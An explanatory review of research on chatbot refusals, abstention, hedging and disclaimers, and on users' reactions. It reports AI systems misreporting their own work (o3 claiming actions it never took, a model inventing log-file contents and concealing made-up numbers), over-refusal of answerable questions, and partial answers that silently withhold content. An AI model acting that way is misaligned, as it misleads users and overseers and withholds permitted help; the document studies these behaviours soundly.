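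The same difference appears in how often people repeated a request. Requests to read the web came from 144 internet addresses (a rough stand-in for users), and 26 of those addresses made them in more than one conversation. Requests for non-text output came from 62 addresses, none of which made them in more than one conversation. Users may stop believing the chatbot can do a task when it visibly fails, but not when it fakes success. However, people whose requests visibly failed may have stopped using the chatbot altogether, and the records aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

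The refusal rates are rough estimates. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which misses gentler admissions. For images, code and calculations, they also left out conversations where the user seemed happy to receive a program instead, which probably raises those rates. The models are old, and many current chatbots can search the web and run code, so the same request may now succeed in one product and fail in a similar-looking one.

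### Do models decline the right questions?

When the issue is missing knowledge, a model can answer a question that has no answer, which makes the absence of a refusal less reassuring. It can also decline a question it could have answered correctly, so a refusal is weaker evidence that it doesn't know the answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) measured the first error in 20 models, using more than 35,000 questions that models should abstain from answering. In one example, a dog's owner says the prescribed dose is 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A good reply would ask for the weight or explain that the dose depends on it, and the benchmark counts both as abstentions, along with "I don't know". The models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers and almost never on one set of medical questions.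 Larger Llama models did no better than smaller ones.

Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made this error more common. Two models with this training abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from. They often filled in the missing facts themselves, and sometimes gave a definite answer after reasoning that expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap: reasoning models had internal information that a problem was unsolvable, but their answers did not disclose this to the user.

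Those results are from models of 2024 and early 2025, but *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found the same tendency in the newer GPT 5.4 family. It tested whether models would decline robot instructions that didn't fit the accompanying picture. The more reasoning effort the GPT 5.4 models used, the less they abstained. Across all six models tested, the abstention rate was 41% when the object in the instruction was missing, but under 3% when it was unclear which object the instruction meant.

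A model can look very accurate because it declines so many questions, including ones it should answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites HalluLens, a test by Bang and colleagues in which Llama-3.1-405B, a 2024 model, wrongly refused 56.77% of answerable factual questions. On the same task, it had the lowest rate of false statements among the answers it did give. The paper also cites OR-Bench, which tests the refusal of harmless requests and found large differences between model families.

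Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, measured both errors in current models. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research, each in two versions. One version listed the right answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". The other replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one, so abstaining was the only correct choice. Each model answered both versions three times.

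The last column of the table is an estimate, calculated from the study's published rates, of how often a model was right when it chose to answer and the right answer was on the list.

| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer removed | Right when it answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
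| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

Removing the right answer raised the models' abstention rate by only five percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically reliable only for Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra abstained just 1.2 times as often when the right answer was missing. If half the questions in a set lack a right answer, an abstention from Astra raises the chance that a given question is one of them from 50% to only 54%.

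Astra's abstentions seem to reveal more about what it knows than GPT-5.6-sol's do. On questions that listed the right answer, Astra was right about 92% of the time when it chose an answer, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6-sol, which almost never abstained. But Astra abstained so often that it got only about a third of these questions right, while GPT-5.6-sol got well over half. Unless Astra knows much less about the Arctic than GPT-5.6-sol, it declined many questions it could have answered.

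An abstention from Astra therefore means something very different from one from GPT-5.6-sol, even when the wording is identical. Language models wrote and screened the questions, and Wilcox and colleagues did not have Arctic scientists check them, so some of the answers marked correct may be wrong. Every question also gave the models an explicit option to abstain, whereas in ordinary conversation they would have to decline without being offered that option.

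### What happens when partial help replaces refusal?

Many models no longer simply answer or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to judge whether a request looked malicious, then to comply fully or refuse outright. The paper illustrates the weakness of this approach with two questions that asked for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. One sounded like an engineering exercise, and the other was blunter. OpenAI's o3 model answered the first in full and refused the second in a single sentence.

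Safe-completion training judges the reply instead of the request. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It then practises on many requests. For each reply, graders based on language models give a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

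r = h × s

Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe general answer might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model earns the highest reward by giving as much help as the safety rules allow.

Users seem to get more help this way. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether they had the old or the new safety training. Reviewers read both models' replies to 2,000 requests on topics related to illicit behaviour. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old model's in 30%. They rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, against 87% for the old model.

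Partial help can also make a limit clearer than a refusal. In reply to the fireworks question, GPT-5 listed the details it would not give, explained that they could enable harm, and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data. A professional reading this would know what was missing and where to find it. The training encourages such replies, since replies score higher on helpfulness when they give clear reasons and relevant alternatives.

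A partial answer can also make it harder to see what the model is withholding. Under the policy Yuan and colleagues describe, a model may answer a question about car thieves' most effective methods with only a broad overview of well-known ones. If the overview doesn't mention this restriction, a crime novelist who reads it can't tell whether the model is withholding details, doesn't know them, or assumed that a short answer would do. A bare refusal is less useful but makes clear that something is missing.

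The reward formula has no separate term for telling users that an answer is incomplete, so a vague answer that reads as complete could still score well. How often this happens is unknown. Yuan and colleagues measured safety, helpfulness and reviewers' preferences, but not whether readers noticed what had been left out. Li and colleagues found that 90% of refusals were explicit, but they analysed the wording only of replies that delivered none of the task. This excluded the 4% of replies that delivered part of it, where a hidden gap is most likely.

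A model can explain a refusal and suggest alternatives while still making clear what it won't do. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's internal activity so that it still refuses, but also explains why and offers something constructive.

### What do developers ask models to disclose?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, sets a general rule that a model should say explicitly when it can't fulfil an instruction and then do whatever it can. In one example, a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, but the chatbot's operator allows only metric units. OpenAI recommends that the chatbot say it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. It rejects a bare refusal as unhelpful and an unexplained answer in kilometres as misleading.

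Even the recommended reply doesn't make clear whether the model is unable to help or has been told not to. The model could easily convert kilometres to miles, but "I can't" may suggest otherwise. The wording is partly deliberate, because operators may want to keep their instructions confidential. When such instructions conflict with a request, OpenAI wants the model to acknowledge the conflict only in broad terms.

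OpenAI sometimes recommends a refusal that gives no reason. If a chatbot has confidential instructions never to use the word "delve" and a user asks whether they mention it, OpenAI recommends "Sorry, I can't help with that", so that the model neither lies nor reveals the instruction. It recommends the same reply when a user asks for help multiplying a dangerous pathogen. A user who sees only the refusal can't tell whether it comes from a trivial rule or a serious safety limit. OpenAI also permits an untruthful reply when nothing else would protect confidential information.

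OpenAI's commitment to explain its rules applies mainly to the document that sets them out, not to each refusal. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow that document, so a user can't assume that an answer without a disclaimer is complete.

These examples come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. The October 2026 version is organised around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026). One of these is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged this version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice.

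### Can a chatbot describe its own limits?

When a user asks a chatbot why it refused, its account of itself may be wrong. In one WildChat conversation, a user shared links to two data files and the model asked for them as attachments. When the user asked how to attach a file, the model replied that it couldn't receive files. In another, the model reported numbers that it had supposedly drawn with a random function. It said they were made up only after the user questioned it repeatedly.

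Many of a chatbot's limits come from the product rather than the model. The operator decides whether the chatbot can search the web or run code, and the same model can work with or without these tools. If the conversation doesn't list the model's tools, the model's description of them is a guess.

Models can also misreport what they have just done. O'Brien and colleagues quote a technical report on OpenAI's o3, a newer model than those in WildChat. According to the report, o3 often claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, and it defended these claims at length when users confronted it.

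A chatbot that truthfully says it can't provide something may make it up if the user keeps asking. One WildChat user repeatedly asked for the contents of a log file that didn't exist. The model first correctly explained that the file name was a placeholder from its own example and that it had no access to such a file. After several more requests, it invented the contents. The final answer was the least accurate, but a user might take it as proof that the model could have answered all along and had merely been unwilling.

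In other WildChat conversations, the model correctly told users that it could not browse the internet or run Python. O'Brien and colleagues did not count how often such statements were right, so their study can't give an error rate. Barkan and colleagues' tests of advance estimates suggest that a chatbot's answer to "Can you do this task?" is somewhat informative but tends to be too optimistic.

Users can better test whether a chatbot lacks a tool by giving it a task that requires the tool than by asking about it, as long as they can check the result. Asking for 1 + 1 reveals nothing about whether a chatbot has a calculator, since any model can answer without one. Asking it to quote a line from a web page the user published that morning is a better test of web access, because the model can't have learned the line in training. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers spare users this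 work by showing a chatbot's tools outside the conversation, for instance as icons or a short on-screen list. They suggest that marking the tools a chatbot lacks may matter more than marking those it has, because people tend to overestimate what it can do.

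## How do users act on expressed uncertainty?

Users are less likely to accept an answer when the chatbot expresses doubt about it, and some look the matter up instead. Whether this improves their decisions depends on whether the chatbot expresses doubt about the answers that are wrong and whether users can find better ones elsewhere.

### How strongly do people react to a hedge?

When people know nothing about a subject, they can decide whether to rely on a reply almost entirely by its wording. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people trivia questions about the capitals of little-known countries, each with the opening words of an AI agent's reply but not the answer itself. Participants chose between relying on the agent and looking the answer up later. They relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time when its reply began with a phrase like "I'm certain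 it's", but only about 10% of the time when it began with a hedge. The design probably exaggerates the effect, since participants had no information besides the phrase and looking the answer up had no downside.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in full answers. In September 2023, 404 US crowdworkers answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The AI was right on four of the eight questions. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so right and wrong answers were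 equally likely to have one.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

(These are estimates from statistical models, so the overall figures are not exact averages of the last two columns. People without the AI never saw its answers, so their 58.4% is how often they happened to reach the same one.)

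First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with answers and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. But the two hedged groups did not differ reliably from each other on either measure, so these results don't show that first-person hedges work better. When hedged and unhedged answers are compared within each group, impersonal hedges reduced agreement more (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than first-person hedges did (from 79.5% to 73.4%, not significant).

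First-person hedges may also have made people more careful with answers that had no hedge. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the group that saw first-person hedges on other answers were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. When the AI was wrong and did hedge, the first group was right 52.0% of the time. This breakdown was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

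It may seem odd that random hedges helped at all. They helped because the AI was wrong half the time and participants could search the web, so extra caution often paid off. With a more accurate system, the same caution could do harm. An impersonal hedge made people about 15 percentage points more likely to be right when the AI was wrong, but about 12 points less likely when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same for an AI that is right a share p of the time, a random hedge would change people's accuracy, in percentage points, by

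15.2 × (1 − p) − 11.7 × p.

This is positive only when p is below about 0.57. The same calculation for first-person hedges gives a limit of roughly 0.7. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time would therefore have to hedge mostly on its errors for the hedges to improve people's answers.

Hedges reduced overreliance but did not remove it. The group with no AI was the most accurate, and 93% of its answers drew on a web search, compared with 19% in the group that saw the AI without hedges. When the AI was wrong, even people who saw first-person hedges did much worse than people who never saw its answers.

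Most people who saw hedges understood them roughly as intended. Of 186 participants, 102 thought the system expressed doubt because it had trouble answering the question, for example because its sources conflicted. A few thought it was following a rule about medical advice or avoiding liability, and someone who reads a hedge as legal caution has less reason to check the answer.

### Can people tell which answers are right?

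Agreement with an answer doesn't measure how likely people thought it was to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to estimate that probability. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional difficulty, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' internal confidence (the probability they assigned to their answers) ranged from low to high, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

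People who saw the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. They could also barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful that their explanations did not convey. People who thought they knew a subject fairly well were not reliably better at judging the answers.

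In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, in three lengths ranging from a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" to a full paragraph. Participants rated answers as more likely to be correct when the explanation was more confident or longer. The extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, which was not a reliable difference.

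Steyvers and colleagues then simulated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, using ratings from the second experiment. They kept only the ratings where the participant had seen unsure wording on a low-confidence answer, somewhat sure wording on a medium-confidence one, or sure wording on a high-confidence one. In these ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with ordinary explanations. This is good evidence that people can use such wording, but a simulation can't show how they would respond to a chatbot that always worded its answers this way.

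In the multiple-choice tests, participants also answered each question themselves. They judged the model better in the matched cases, but their own answers were no more accurate. Across these tests, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Users who notice that an answer is doubtful gain little without another source to check. Most participants in these tests lacked the expertise to improve on such an answer, but in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where participants could search the web, accuracy did rise.

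### What do people make of an answer without a hedge?

People seem to treat a plain answer as a confident one. In the test with capital cities, participants relied on answers that opened with phrases such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers whose openings expressed certainty. A model that leaves out its doubts will therefore sound sure to most readers.

Language models in 2023 usually did not express uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of the answers contained any phrase expressing certainty or doubt. Across prompts that asked for such phrases or for step-by-step reasoning, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Nearly half of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

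Human feedback may help to explain this reluctance. Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model on different ways of naming a capital city. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The model penalized hedges heavily, although the human ratings used to train it showed only a small preference against them. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts people rejected and 4.47% of those they preferred. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters do not seem to have liked displays of certainty.

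People's reactions to hedges, like their interpretations of them, can depend on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked bilingual people to decide, in English and in their other language, whether to rely on an AI agent's reply or look the answer up. Those who spoke Japanese were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. This may be because hedging is routine in Japanese, so readers take a hedge less seriously.

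Readers can cancel out the benefit of a model that hedges more by discounting its hedges. Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o with equal numbers of confident and doubtful example answers in five languages. It hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers, but used strongly confident wording in 42% of its English answers and 80% of its Mandarin ones. The researchers concluded that the risk of overreliance remained high in Japanese too, because readers discounted the hedges.

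The findings about models will go out of date faster than those about people. How often a model hedges can change with the next round of training, and most of the models in these experiments are now several generations old. People's tendencies to read a plain answer as confident and to find a long explanation more convincing do not depend on a particular model, so they may last longer, but they could still change as people gain experience with chatbots.

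### Does more detailed uncertainty help?

A single percentage can't show which parts of a reply are doubtful, so marking the doubt in each part seems natural. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people in the United States, most of whom had a university degree. As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from an AI that was right on four of them. All participants saw the same text, which GPT-4o mini had written in advance.

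The four groups, with 48 people in each, differed in how the screen showed uncertainty:

- **None:** the reply alone.
- **Whole reply:** a bar with one percentage for the entire reply.
- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- **Words:** red shading behind individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

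Participants could open links in the reply or search the web in a panel beside it. The researchers recorded these checks, participants' answers, and how confident participants were in those answers.

People shown more detailed displays of uncertainty either agreed with the AI more or checked its answers less. Shading individual words raised agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%. The diagram of reasoning steps left agreement about the same, but participants who saw it opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and web searches fell from 34% to 25%. The single percentage had no reliable effect on agreement or checking. Both the percentage and the diagram lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, from 4.25 out of 5 to 4.09 and 3.96 respectively.

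None of the displays reliably changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. People in all four groups agreed more with right replies than with wrong ones, but no display reliably widened that difference. Therefore, although the word-shading group agreed more often, it was not clearly better at telling right replies from wrong ones.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside checks. It laid out the case for and against the answer, and one participant said the tool had already summarized the key information. But the percentages in the diagram came from the same model as the reply, so they could share its mistakes. The researchers also suggest that the word shading reassured people about the unmarked parts of the reply. But the model also assigns high probability to predictable wording, so a false statement in familiar words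 might have little shading. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what needed checking, while others found it distracting.

These results don't isolate the effect of detail, because a bar, a diagram and shaded text also differ in appearance and in how much work they take to read, and their scores were calculated in different ways. The researchers compared the groups on about ten measures, so one or two of the significant differences could be due to chance. The scores were also uncorrected and may have been overconfident, and more accurate scores might have helped people more.

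Many participants were wary of the AI even without an uncertainty display. Several said they checked its replies because chatbots had given them wrong answers before. When the AI expressed no doubt, people agreed with it 67.4% of the time in this experiment and 80.9% of the time in Kim and colleagues' earlier one. Growing experience with chatbots could explain part of the difference, as could the different replies, the more educated participants or the search panel next to each question.

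### Why do standing disclaimers do so little?

Unlike a hedge, a disclaimer that appears with every answer can't help users decide which ones to check. At most, it can make them more cautious about all of them.

Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. A disclaimer then makes the user ten percentage points less likely to accept each answer, whether right or wrong. The user now avoids two more wrong answers but also rejects eight more right ones. The disclaimer is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

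A disclaimer may not lower users' trust overall. In an online experiment in Germany in October 2023, 508 adults read a chat in which a fictional chatbot discussed the safety of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some also saw a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality. The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

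Many participants may not have taken in the notice, since 55% failed a question about whether they had received information on the chatbot's data sources. But the results were much the same when the researchers excluded them. Participants' ratings were far more strongly linked to their general attitude towards chatbots than to the notice. All the information in the chat was correct, so trusting it less would not have been an improvement.

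Other evidence on disclaimers is mixed. The risk cards in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* lowered trust, but they were much longer than an ordinary notice. Villavicencio and colleagues cite the 2024 study by Metzger and colleagues as evidence that disclaimers can reduce excessive trust, but Degachi and colleagues say the same study found no change in trust. These conflicting summaries are weak support for either conclusion.

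### Is it better to hide doubtful content?

A chatbot could leave out doubtful statements instead of marking them. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared the two approaches in a study of 148 employees of IBM, the researchers' employer. Participants imagined they were journalists and read short biographies that ChatGPT had written about people they didn't know. Human annotators had already labelled 43% of the statements in the biographies as false.

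Each participant saw one of five versions. The first was the original text. The second highlighted the false statements in orange, and the third highlighted the true ones in blue. The fourth replaced the false statements with "[..]", and the fifth made them vague enough to be true. For example, "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s".

Hiding the errors raised trust. When asked how trustworthy they believed the system was, on a five-point scale, people gave an average of 3.87 both when the false statements were removed and when they were made vague, compared with 3.22 for the original text and 3.23 for the text with its errors highlighted. They also rated the two versions without errors as more correct, but not as significantly less complete, perhaps because they knew too little about the subjects to notice what was missing.

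An increase in trust improves calibration only if it brings users' expectations closer to the chatbot's actual accuracy. If a user expects 70% of a chatbot's statements to be true when only 60% are, and that expectation rises to 80% while the chatbot stays the same, the gap grows from 10 points to 20. If the chatbot has meanwhile improved to 85%, the gap shrinks to five. Similarly, a warning that lowers trust improves calibration only if users trusted the chatbot too much before and don't end up trusting it far too little.

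People in Do and Geyer's experiment had good reason to trust the edited biographies more. The annotators had identified the errors and the researchers had reviewed the vague wording, so the text was more accurate. It is harder to say whether trust rose by the right amount, because a score of 3.87 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular share of true statements.

Participants also judged whether individual statements from the original biographies were true. They could use the text they had seen and a link to Wikipedia. They judged 86% of the statements correctly when the errors had been removed and 90% when the errors had been made vague, compared with 78% for the original text. With orange highlights, they judged only 66% correctly, even though the highlights marked exactly the false statements. Only the differences from the highlighted version were statistically significant, so the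 experiment doesn't show that removing errors or making them vague led to better judgments than leaving them unmarked. Any advantage could also arise partly because people are less likely to believe a false statement they have never read.

An ordinary chatbot has no human annotators to find its errors, so it would have to rely on an automatic filter. Suppose the filter removes 70% of false statements and 10% of true ones. If a text contains 57 true statements and 43 false ones, about 51 true and 13 false statements remain. The share of false statements falls from 43% to about a fifth, but nothing marks the ones that remain. Readers might trust this text as much as one from which a human had removed every error. They would also lose about six true statements, and if the filter used vague wording instead of "[..]", they might not realize that anything was missing. Do and Geyer acknowledge that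 real filters may hide correct content, and they say their findings do not apply to high-stakes decisions that need human checking.

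## Do users take a refusal as caution, as failure or as a rule?

Users mostly treat a refusal as an unhelpful reply rather than a sign of caution. They are less satisfied with a refusal than with a false answer, and refusals don't make them believe the chatbot's other answers more. They seem to mind refusals on ethical grounds more than admissions of inability, though an explanation or partial help can soften the reaction.

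### How do people rate refusals and false answers?

Nahar and colleagues compared correct answers, false answers and refusals in one experiment. In February 2026, 599 people in the United States each read 18 general questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum, and watched an AI system appear to type its reply. The researchers had generated the replies in advance with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The false answers were deliberately generated hallucinations, wrong but believable. The refusals began by saying that the system was "unable to answer that question".

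Participants saw zero, two or four refusals. Half of those who saw refusals also got a reason with each one, either that the system had found too little information or that the information conflicted. In all five groups, half of the actual answers were correct and half false. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply, and the accuracy of every answer, from 1 to 5.

| Group | Satisfaction: correct | Satisfaction: false | Satisfaction: refusal | Rated accuracy: correct | Rated accuracy: false |
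|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Two, unexplained | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 |
| Two, explained | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 |
| Four, unexplained | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 |
| Four, explained | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 |

Participants preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones. The false answers' accuracy rating of about 3 out of 5 suggests that participants doubted them but didn't reject them, so they might still prefer a refusal to an answer they knew was wrong. They also hadn't asked the questions themselves and lost nothing if an answer was false. Someone about to act on medical advice might value a refusal more.

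When people saw two refusals, giving a reason raised their satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When they saw four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation can't make up for a system that repeatedly fails to answer. But people who saw four explained refusals read each of the two stock reasons twice, so they may have tired of the wording.

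Participants disliked individual refusals, but this did not carry over to their opinion of the system as a whole. After the 18 replies, the five groups gave the system similar scores on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. Participants were also divided on whether a refusal is a sign of failure, with an average rating of 2.99, near the middle of the scale.

People with a strong need for definite answers were an exception. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that did. They also rated correct answers only 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for people with a weak need. The users who most prefer a chatbot that always answers may therefore be among the worst at noticing its mistakes.

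### Do refusals make the other answers more believable?

A refusal could in principle raise trust in the answers a chatbot does give. The user would have to infer that the chatbot refuses when its confidence is low, and that its answers are therefore more likely to be right than those of a chatbot that answers everything.

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that people reasoned this way. Correct answers from the systems that refused got slightly lower accuracy ratings than those from the system that never did, and false answers got about the same. None of these differences was statistically significant. Participants did read a refusal as doubt about that particular question. They guessed the AI's confidence was about 46 percentage points lower when it refused than when it answered. But they didn't think a system that sometimes refused was any more confident in the answers it gave.

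Participants were right not to trust the system's answers more when it refused other questions. The experimenters had chosen which questions it would refuse, and half of its answers were false however often it refused, so the refusals carried no information about whether its answers were true.

Users have reason to trust a system's answers more because it sometimes refuses if it refuses mainly where it would otherwise have been wrong. Suppose a system would get nine of 18 questions right if it answered them all, but it declines four. If all four answers would have been wrong, nine of the 14 it gives are right, or 64%. If two would have been wrong, seven are right, which is still 50%. If none would have been wrong, only five are right, or 36%.

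In general, let w be the share of its would-be wrong answers that a system withholds, and c the share of its would-be right ones. Refusing then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by

(1 − c) / (1 − w).

This is greater than one only when w is greater than c. In the first case above, w is 4/9 and c is 0, so the odds rise from 9:9 to 9:5.

Policy refusals usually give no reason to expect a model's other answers to be more accurate. A chatbot that won't explain how to pick a lock may be good or bad at tax law. Similarly, a chatbot's statement that it can't access the web is no guide to its accuracy on questions that don't need the web. Abstentions are more promising as evidence of accuracy, but a user would still need to know how well the model chooses when to abstain. Even a model that chooses well may be less accurate than one that never abstains, if the second model knows more.

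Two features of the experiment would have made such an inference hard to detect. The replies came in random order, so about a third of the answers appeared before the first refusal when there were two refusals, and about a fifth when there were four. The ratings of those answers couldn't reflect the refusals. Many of the answers also looked doubtful, which is evidence that the system didn't answer only when it was likely to be right. People might draw the inference about a chatbot whose answers seem sound.

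### Do people mind a rule more than a limitation?

Votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a request to two models and choose the better reply, suggest that users judge a refusal partly by the reason for it. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single request. A classifier sorted the replies into ordinary answers, refusals on ethical grounds and "technical" refusals, which covered both missing abilities and missing knowledge. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Many comparisons ended in a tie. Against an ordinary answer, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals 4%.

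Voters seem to have objected more to the lack of help than to the mention of ethics. Replies that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 38% of the time, about as often as ordinary answers. Voters penalized ethical refusals less when the request was clearly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request. So some users do accept a refusal as a reasonable rule.

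The votes can't show how much of the gap between ethical and technical refusals comes from the reason given, because users get the two kinds in response to different requests. If someone asks for today's gold price and neither model has live data, one may decline while the other makes up a figure, and a voter who notices has good reason to prefer the refusal. Pasch's data also cover older models, and a vote records which reply someone liked better, not how far they would trust the model.

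The wording of a chatbot's refusal also affects how users react to it. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared styles of denial in a small experiment with about 105 people. According to Nahar and colleagues' summary, participants found brief denials without a reason the most frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant than more informative ones.

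Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested whether the user's own intentions change the reaction. Each of 480 people in the United States rated eight replies, for a total of 3,840 ratings. The requests sounded neutral, but each came with a motive for the participant to adopt. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend a particular group. GPT-4o had written replies in five styles:

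- **Direct refusal:** a short "I can't answer that."
- **Explanation:** a refusal with a reason.
- **Redirection:** a refusal that offers related, safer information.
- **Partial compliance:** a vague or general answer that doesn't mention refusing anything.
- **Full compliance:** a complete answer.

People liked full compliance best, whichever motive they had adopted. Partial compliance came next, lowering ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Explanations and redirections fell between partial compliance and direct refusal.

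People's motives had almost no effect on what they considered ethically appropriate, while the style of the reply strongly predicted it. Motive did affect how people reacted to refusals, and those playing a malicious role responded more negatively than those with innocent motives.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that what a model does shapes what people think it should do. If so, users partly learn the rule for refusals from the chatbot instead of judging it against a fixed rule of their own, and a chatbot that refuses too much could come to seem normal. A simpler explanation is that people call a reply appropriate because they liked it. The role-play also weakens the finding about motive, because the researchers couldn't check that participants kept to their roles, and someone pretending to want offensive jokes may not react like someone who does want them.

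Partial compliance may also be popular partly because it leaves out any statement of refusal by design. Some people may not have noticed that the model was holding something back.

### Do people leave after a refusal?

The effect of a refusal on what users do next differs between models and groups of users. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied this effect in two public collections of chatbot conversations, looking only at requests that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky. Because language models are partly random, the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev compared what the two users did next, which helps to separate the effect of the refusal from that of the request.

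The data allowed 13 fairly precise estimates, each for one model in one set of conversations. In seven, a refusal lowered the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

People who make risky requests often stop early whatever the reply, so simply comparing refused and answered requests would have been misleading. With Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. When Kireyev accounted for the content and riskiness of the requests, the estimate fell to 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

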